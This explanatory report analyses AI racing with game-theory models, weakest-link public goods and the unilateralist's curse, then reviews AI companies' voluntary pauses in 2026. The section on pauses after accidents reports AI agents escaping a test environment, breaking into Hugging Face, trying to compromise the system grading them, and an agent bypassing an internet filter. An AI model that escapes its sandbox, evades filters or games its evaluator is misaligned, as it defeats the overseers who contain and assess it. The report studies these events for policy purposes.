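Abraham and colleagues let two countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The first to succeed gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, *c*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

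(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the shared loss from accelerating is greater than the gain from accelerating alone, the countries are in a coordination game, in which both can safely stay at the baseline as long as each expects the other to. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 40, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent. The gain is 0.3 × 60, or 18, so a shared loss above 18 would be enough to make restraint possible.

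Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine the same choice after two powers have signed an agreement, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of chips that could prove how their owners use them. They assume that continued cooperation is worth 1, that winning a race is worth 1.5, and that a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Defecting is then worthwhile only if the defector has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56 per cent chance is enough. The power that is behind could try to keep the leader from racing by offering it a larger share of the benefits of cooperation.

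Both models treat catastrophe somewhat differently from the example. Aarne and Petrie count defeat by a rival as at least as bad as catastrophe, and they accept that this may understate the temptation to defect. Abraham and colleagues assume the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so in their one-off game a country always wants to accelerate if its rival does.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until somebody develops AGI. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. The threat works well if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and both countries gain more in the meantime from steady progress than from a race. It works less well when AGI seems close, which is when a limit would matter most, because a country that cheats may win before the punishment takes effect.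 Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), extends its games to dangers that accumulate over time, which could create the conditions for cooperation.

### Leaders and laggards

Rivals are rarely equally advanced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a laggard. Each can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause for complete safety. If both pause, one still eventually wins, but safely. The result depends on how bad each state thinks losing control would be, compared with how good a safe victory would be.

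Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. Both states race if they think a loss of control would do little enough harm, and both pause, whatever the other does, if they think it would be ruinous. In between, each may prefer that both pause but fear that the other will not. Finally, the leader may pause while the laggard races, because the leader's pause gives the laggard its only real chance to overtake.

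Their formulas show how much a gap between the states matters. In a contest where the winner gets everything and there is little uncertainty about how to succeed, a joint pause between level states becomes stable once each thinks a loss of control would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever its rival does. If one state leads by enough to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the laggard won't join a pause unless it thinks a loss of control would be at least 3.6 times as bad. If each thinks it would be twice as bad, level rivals could pause if they trusted each other, but with this gap the laggard would race even if the leader were sure to pause.

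A pause is also easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller. Greater uncertainty about whether anybody can build superintelligence helps too, because a state then gains less by rushing. When the measure of uncertainty doubles, the value at which evenly matched rivals can sustain a joint pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.8.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, so a moratorium may soon be in each state's interest. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. It shows that concern has spread, but not how much power a government would give up because of it. Two of the paper's authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe.

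### Rivals who can respond to each other

In most of these models, the rivals choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-seeking firms can change their development speed at any time, choosing anything from a complete stop to a maximum. Safety improves at a fixed rate, *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The safety level is therefore much like a limit on capabilities that rises as safeguards improve.

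Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with "pacing", in which the leader waits for safety or its rival to catch up. A firm's profit rises with its own progress at a rate *α* and falls with its rival's progress at a rate *β*. If the risk is below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), the firms race and cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*) × *α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. Between those values, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

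With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up so that *g* was 0.75, and the risk were the same at any distance ahead of safety, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A risk of 0.6 would then be enough to rule out permanent racing, which it was not before. Faster safety research makes restraint easier as well as making AI safer. Pacing is also easier for patient firms. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would take too long and would not remove the danger in the meantime.

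Between the cutoffs, even a small cost can discourage a firm from slowing down first. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing makes only about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. That loss is enough to keep it racing, although both firms would do better if they both kept to a safe pace.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a cheat can build a longer lead before its rival finds out. At intermediate risks, pacing fails if the rival finds out too late. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge does harm because each team commits only once and can use what it knows only to decide how much caution to give up. When rivals can respond to a breach, the same knowledge also deters breaches.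 Frontier developers can change course every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation, provided they learn of a breach in time.

There is more agreement on the effect of the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which an industry with a fixed pool of resources puts more of them into speed when it is split into more firms.

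### Whether there is a race to win

In all of these models, whoever gets ahead safely wins a prize. Some critics object even to the word "race" because it implies that someone can win. They argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would not serve the company or country that built it, so being first would be worth nothing.

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, on those same assumptions, a race makes war between great powers, loss of control over AI, and damage to liberal democracy more likely. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the sound strategy.

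Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether even a well-controlled AI would let its owner dominate everyone else. A small lead might not be enough, and a large one would be hard to keep because rivals could steal the model, copy it by distillation or sabotage the data centre. A sudden acceleration in AI research might produce a larger lead, but it would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI, in which case the owner could not use it to dominate anyone.

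Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a simple table of payoffs for the racing view, in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They reduce the value of a joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because domination is doubtful. Racing is then no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races, so these payoffs alone do not justify restraint. Their case for restraint also depends on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

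In July 2025 they denied that a race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment, researchers who still moved between countries and the many open-weight models. They warned that acting as though there were a race could start one. By September 2026, Reddy was describing in The Indian Express a technological race that each side believed it must not lose. Whether or not those beliefs are correct, each government has to plan for how the other will act on them.

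Many people disagree with these critics and think there is something to win. The LessWrong post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays on AI were widely read in Washington. He argued that a country a few months behind on AGI could be left behind permanently, which would make any arms control agreement unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but by the safety movement's own account, building a superintelligence amounts to using it. If a rival built one in secret and kept control of it, there would be no time to retaliate. Ash concludes that holding back makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

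That figure is right only if catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. This is a strange assumption when the catastrophe is human extinction, but some people may come close to holding it. One commenter on the post suggested that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see fast development as the difference between dying and living almost forever. The post's author doubted that government officials think this way but thought company heads might. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

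According to the LessWrong post, two company heads, Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI, have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. If catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they are at or above the point where a joint halt becomes stable. Yet both have kept developing AI, apart from the occasional pause. Players in an assurance game would do the same if neither trusted the other to stop, so this does not prove that they privately think the danger is small.

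A developer may also accept that AI is dangerous but trust its own work more than its rivals'. Suppose each side in the example puts the risk at 5 per cent if it gets there first and at 20 per cent if its rival does. Crossing yields +5 if the rival holds. If the rival crosses, holding yields −26 and crossing yields about −11, because a side that crosses may still get there first and use the system it considers safer. Each side therefore crosses whatever the other does, and each can truthfully say it is trying to reduce the danger. Telling them that nobody wins if a superintelligence is uncontrolled would not stop them, since each expects to control its own.

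## Why one capable group can undo the restraint of all the others

If ten developers keep a limit and one ignores it, the limit may protect nobody or it may remove most of the danger, depending on how their efforts combine. Economists have studied this question for other benefits that countries share, such as a stable climate and the eradication of a disease.

### Whose effort counts

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to supply it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. Economists traditionally assumed that its supply was the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) described two other rules, best-shot, where the supply equals the largest contribution, and weakest-link, where it equals the smallest.

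Suppose four countries contribute 9, 8, 8 and 1. The sum is 26, the best shot is 9 and the weakest link is 1. If the first three each contribute one more, the sum rises to 29 and the best shot to 10, but the weakest link stays at 1 because only the fourth country can raise it.

Scott Barrett, the economist who ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, gives real examples in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, so it doesn't matter which country makes them. The polio vaccines were a best shot, because researchers developed them in the United States for Americans, and the whole world now uses them. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others.

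Avoiding a dangerous AI system is most like eradicating a disease. With climate change, partial participation still helps. If countries that produce three quarters of the world's emissions halve them and the rest do nothing, global emissions fall by more than a third, minus any emissions that move abroad with industry. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. But if the owners of three quarters of the world's AI chips stop at a limit, the owners of the other quarter can still build the dangerous system if they have enough chips to train it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, conclude that a halt must extend to all countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation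 that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

A country with no large data centres can't break such a limit, however reckless its government. Whether the limit holds therefore depends on the least careful actor among those able to break it, and the number of those actors matters a great deal.

### Why the last holdout may not join

Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than other public goods, because nobody can rely on a neighbour to make up for his own neglect. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly supported the theory that free riding is least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule.

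Smallpox shows how this can work between countries. Barrett's chapter explains that once every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one has a strong incentive to do the same, because its own effort completes the eradication and it never has to vaccinate again. Eradicating smallpox took about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. Some poor countries still needed outside money, and the programme nearly failed.

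Once every other AI developer has stopped, the last one has no competitors at the frontier, and in the two-player example with a 5 per cent risk it gains by continuing. It shares the smallpox country's incentive to cooperate only if it believes that crossing the limit would probably ruin it. An AI limit can therefore require every developer to take part even if it doesn't give all of them a reason to.

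In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett puts goods that countries supply by *not* doing something, such as nuclear non-proliferation and bans on nuclear testing, in a separate class called mutual restraint. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduced his classification and argued that governments able to develop superintelligence would need such restraint. Barrett considers these agreements hard to enforce.

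Developers can also use the weakest-link argument as an excuse for not holding back. If one actor is certain to cross the limit and one is enough to cause the disaster, nobody else's restraint achieves anything. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Several developers could reason this way about one another, and each would then be helping to make the belief true.

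### When partial restraint still helps

The comparison with eradication is exact only if a single project over the limit is certain to cause the disaster. Otherwise, each project over the limit adds some risk, so each one that stops reduces the total. If ten projects are over the limit, each with the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, and nine of them stop, the total risk falls to the chance that the remaining project causes one.

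| Risk from each project | Total risk with ten projects | Total risk with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 90% |

If each of the ten projects carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, stopping nine removes most of the total risk, but if each carries a 90 per cent risk, stopping nine removes only a tenth of it. People who think superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal are therefore right, on their own assumptions, to insist on a limit without exceptions, while people who put the risk at a few per cent should see considerable value in an incomplete limit. Stopping nine helps less if the projects share a flaw, because the tenth alone may then be nearly as dangerous as all ten together.

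Treating risk as the sum of each developer's contribution makes more sense for misuse and ordinary accidents than for a permanent loss of control. With each additional developer, there is another company someone could steal a model from and another set of staff who could misconfigure a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that coalitions are usually better placed to address AI risks than individual companies or countries. For risks that add up in this way, an incomplete coalition can still be worth having.

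Partial restraint also gains time, though perhaps only months if just the leading country stops. The remaining developer may be less hurried because it has fewer rivals close behind. But this helps only if it uses the time to work on safeguards.

AI Impacts classes a technical solution for making superintelligence safe as a best-shot good, because one country's solution could serve everyone. This supports Amodei's hope that careful developers can compensate for careless ones. But a solution protects the world only if every capable developer adopts it, so adoption is again a weakest-link problem.

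### How the most optimistic actor decides for all

One actor can undo the others' restraint even if nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some irreversible step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each makes a fallible estimate of whether it would do good. If the step is harmful, nearly all of them may realise this and hold back, but it will still happen if one agent mistakenly judges it beneficial and acts.

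This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Similarly, it took only one scientist to bring about the births of gene-edited babies in 2018.

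Let *p* be the chance that any one actor wrongly decides to proceed, and *N* the number of actors. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance that at least one proceeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the actors share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half.

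| Number of actors | *p* = 1%, independent | *p* = 10%, independent | *p* = 10%, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 25% |
| 11 | 10% | 69% | 39% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 49% |

At *p* = 10 per cent, each actor is right nine times out of ten, but a group of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one that is wrong. Developers also face the choice again with each new model. If five developers each judged independently on three occasions, the chance that at least one would proceed would be 79 per cent.

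AI developers' judgements are not independent, because developers read the same research, use similar tests and hire from one another. If they always agreed, the chance that at least one would wrongly proceed would stay at 10 per cent however many there were. But when developers who share evidence are wrong, they make the same mistake and all proceed, which is worse if the harm rises with the number of projects.

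Actors also differ in their *p*. If four developers each have a 2 per cent chance of proceeding and a fifth has a 60 per cent chance, the chance that at least one proceeds is 63 per cent. Making the first four perfectly cautious would reduce it only to 60 per cent. Efforts to make responsible companies more responsible therefore do little about this problem.

The model assumes that errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic and that nobody profits from proceeding. In its notes, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), a working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, accepts that an optimistic bias raises the risk further and that self-interest can also lead to the wrong decision. The paper also points out that people who judged a project harmful may never have acquired the ability to carry it out. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build is less likely to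 found a company to build it, so the developers close to reaching a limit may be more optimistic than experts in general.

### What would lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Their first and simplest remedy is to share evidence and arguments, but sometimes the evidence is dangerous to share, and well-informed people often still disagree.

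Another remedy is for each actor to demand a larger expected benefit before it proceeds. In one example, where estimates are typically off by 1, an actor working alone should proceed if it estimates the benefit at more than zero. With two actors, each should proceed only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, explains why a careful actor would raise its own standard for proceeding. Its decision matters only if nobody else proceeds, and in that case the others have probably seen reasons against it, which the actor should count as evidence. The post considers 15 researchers who must each decide whether to publish a paper that could be harmful. Each judges the paper correctly 75 per cent of the time, and they think publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a useful one. If they all follow their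 own judgement, a harmful paper is published 99 per cent of the time. By the post's formulas, researchers who reason more carefully publish about 15 per cent of the time when they think the paper is good, which lowers the chance that a harmful paper is published to 43 per cent. That chance hardly changes as more researchers join. A majority vote would get the decision wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

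In Bostrom and colleagues' remaining remedy, actors keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, for example by obeying a law or a vote. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". If no vote is possible, each actor can ask itself whether a majority of those able to proceed would favour proceeding.

The higher standard and the imagined vote are unusual because they require no communication or treaty. A developer that wanted to avoid the curse could apply either one immediately, but it would have to want what is best for everyone and admit that it might be the optimist. A developer that expects to profit from being first, or trusts its own judgement above everyone else's, has no reason to use them. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations that can each carry out a risky project to cool the climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but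 will go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that excluding that nation from the vote might be fair and might encourage others to accept the result, but it would still go ahead with the project.

National laws help by reducing the number of independent decisions. If the 11 main American and Chinese developers named earlier each decide alone, the chance that at least one proceeds is 69 per cent at *p* = 10 per cent. If Washington and Beijing decide for all of them, and each government is as likely to be wrong as a company, the chance falls to 19 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national law leaves the same problem between nations, because the government that has the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

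If every government has to approve a treaty, one government's mistake can block it, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each of five governments has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good agreement, it fails 41 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. Requiring unanimity would therefore make a limit less likely, but if the others could adopt one without it, a government that refused would remain a holdout.

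Conformity is itself open to objection. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with access to them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The 2013 working paper adds that the principle of conformity could strengthen groups that are already powerful, such as a criminal cartel whose members would otherwise desert it. Leading AI companies that deferred to one another could similarly use a safety agreement to protect their market position.

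Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often contain the problem. For instance, a drug researcher can safely pursue a doubtful molecule because years of trials will follow. He also doesn't expect a single city to start a project to cool the whole planet over the world's objections, even if it could afford to. He makes an exception for areas where society has no protections yet, and names future AI as one because it is new, poorly regulated and could cause extreme harm.

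### Who could cross today

The countries and companies with the most computing power are the most obvious candidates to undo the others' restraint. In *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a September 2026 column in The Korea Times, Nicolas Miailhe puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at about 5 per cent, which leaves around 5 per cent for everyone else. Miailhe, who co-founded a diplomatic forum on AI safety, gives no source for these figures, so they are best treated as rough.

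A country with a small share of the world's chips may still have enough to train a frontier model, because training requires a certain number of chips, whatever percentage of the world's supply that is. If the world had ten million suitable chips, for example, 5 per cent would be 500,000. A country with a large total may also have its chips divided among so many owners that none of them can train at the frontier. National shares therefore indicate which governments have leverage, but not how many groups could train a frontier model.

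For a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, such a group would need about 145,000 chips for 100 days, if each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, as in the earlier example. Nvidia's H100 has roughly this speed, and Scher and colleagues say 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 145,000 would cost about $4.5 billion. But the owner can use the chips for many runs. If they last four years, this run accounts for only about $310 million of the price, which is consistent with the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues give for building a leading system. Electricity, buildings and salaries are extra.

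Few organisations can pay this much, and even they rely on a handful of chip makers, a very large power supply and people who know how to train a model. But a holdout that already has its chips can continue for some time after its suppliers cut it off. It might also rent computing power from a company that does little to check its customers. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned comparatively little responsibility to infrastructure providers, even though these companies supply the computing power the dangers depend on.

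### How the number of capable groups grows

These obstacles shrink over time because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. How quickly the requirement is falling now is very uncertain. The table shows how much computation would replace the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run if the requirement fell three-fold or six-fold a year, and how many chips would be needed to finish in 100 days.

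| Years later | FLOP, three-fold fall | Chips | FLOP, six-fold fall | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 145,000 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 145,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 48,000 | 8.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 24,000 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16,000 | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4,000 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5,400 | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 670 |

At the 2025 price, the chips for the three-year run would cost about $170 million at the slower rate and $21 million at the faster one. Many large companies and most governments could afford the first sum, and a well-funded university might afford the second. Cheaper or faster chips would reduce the cost further. If this increased the number of capable groups in the earlier example from 5 to 20, the chance that at least one would proceed would rise from 41 to 88 per cent, even though no group had become less careful.

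Some capable models were trained with far less than 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. They describe both as near the frontier of their time. About 1,200 chips of the kind in the example could complete the DeepSeek run in 100 days, though its developer would have needed more compute for experiments and failed attempts.

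The rate is hard to establish partly because it depends on which capability a researcher holds fixed. For example, a measure based on perplexity would miss the gains from reasoning. Some of the savings may also come from distillation, which would help a laggard reach the limit more than it would help anyone exceed it.

Those who keep the limit also have some control over how fast the requirement falls. Much of the saving comes from research, and if the leading developers stopped doing or publishing it, the requirement would probably fall more slowly. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict some research as well as training. They would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a quarter of what they estimate DeepSeek-R1 used, and allow the parties to change the figure later. Their proposal would prevent some useful work, and research is much harder to observe than a data centre.

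## What AI companies have done without a common rule

Until governments agree on such a ban, each company decides for itself when to stop. Several stopped part of their work in 2026 while competing for the same customers, staff and investors. Their record is the best evidence so far of how much developers will restrain themselves without a common rule.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The company had promised to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures, and Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the new version weakened this pledge. Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model, but not if "we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to the policy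 as quoted in *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026) by the news aggregator Atlas Daily. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, similarly allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A company with such a clause has to wait only when it would lose little by waiting. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so each could usually argue that its lead is not significant. If three developers had this clause and each thought the others were close behind, all three could go ahead with models they considered dangerous.

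The earlier payoff example shows a reason for the clause, though: a side did worst when it held back and its rival crossed. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay by the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that some rival will always refuse.

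According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promised in its founding charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival met these conditions.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that after February "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He thought the older pledges had done some good because Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter. Voluntary policies can also be useful even if companies can break them, since legislators find it easier to require a practice that most of the industry already follows. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and keeps a separate framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

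After weakening the pledge, Anthropic still held back a new model, Mythos, from February to June, and Amodei defended the decision in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Tech Trenches quotes his estimate that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The February clause permits Anthropic to keep pace with its rivals but does not require it to, so outsiders can't predict from the policy when the company will wait.

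### Pauses after accidents

In July, hundreds of the roughly 1,200 AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test environment broke into Hugging Face. The American law firm Holland & Knight reports in *AI Pacing Agreements* that they tried to compromise the system that was grading them. The employees' open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared the same month. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that developers had to coordinate to survive it (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

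Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that for two weeks it stopped some of the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, and on 3 September it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

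Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the employees' letter had caused these pauses. Altman attributed his company's pause to the break-in, and Anthropic paused after break-ins by its own models. One of those models, Mythos 5, had kept assuming it was in a simulation. Each company was therefore responding to its own accident, and there is no sign that either paused because the other had.

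OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". That is plausible, since Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, two days after the incident, but OpenAI does not say how long the pause lasted or quantify the cost.

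### What Amodei offered to do alone

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei's first concern was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

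Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own. In that step, Anthropic would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it follows its own safety practices. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. The second step, common standards and limits on the pace of progress, requires an agreement with other companies in democratic countries, and none existed yet. The third requires authoritarian governments to take part.

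Altman promised to match the offer on evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also supported Amodei but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, which arises before release.

OpenAI's promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one company's safety practice spreading to a rival without an agreement. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. The same pressure may not work for practices that require a company to give up its secrets or its lead. Mowshowitz finds that developers have given evaluators less access than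 they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

Liron Shapira, a critic of Anthropic, objects that a careful company also makes the AI race respectable, since others can point to it as proof that building AI is acceptable (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

The White House took up part of the plan. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company could adopt both measures without delaying its next training run.

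### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which distinguishes it from the summer pauses. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

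Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company planned to try waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are only months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. It looks smaller compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR, which examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before, even if all its work had stopped for six weeks.

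Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Anthropic is the only source for the old and new start dates, and it alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. It also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait.

In its share prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new base model by more than a month. This provides some corroboration, because companies risk legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus. The prospectus had also made the delay public before Amodei announced it. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently did not consider the delay seriously harmful, although index funds also had to buy the shares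 that day.

The episodes of 2026 show that a company acting alone will sometimes give up time and probably revenue for safety. The pauses of known length lasted from two weeks to about four months and covered only part of a company's work. Outsiders have to take the company's word for most of the details. Each company also set its own conditions for starting again, so rivals could not know in advance how long a pause would last.

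### Why Amodei now asks for a law

According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed the White House accord but sees danger if even one company backs out of such voluntary commitments. In Part 2 he therefore calls for compulsory risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. The assessments would cover models a company trains and uses internally as well as those it sells.

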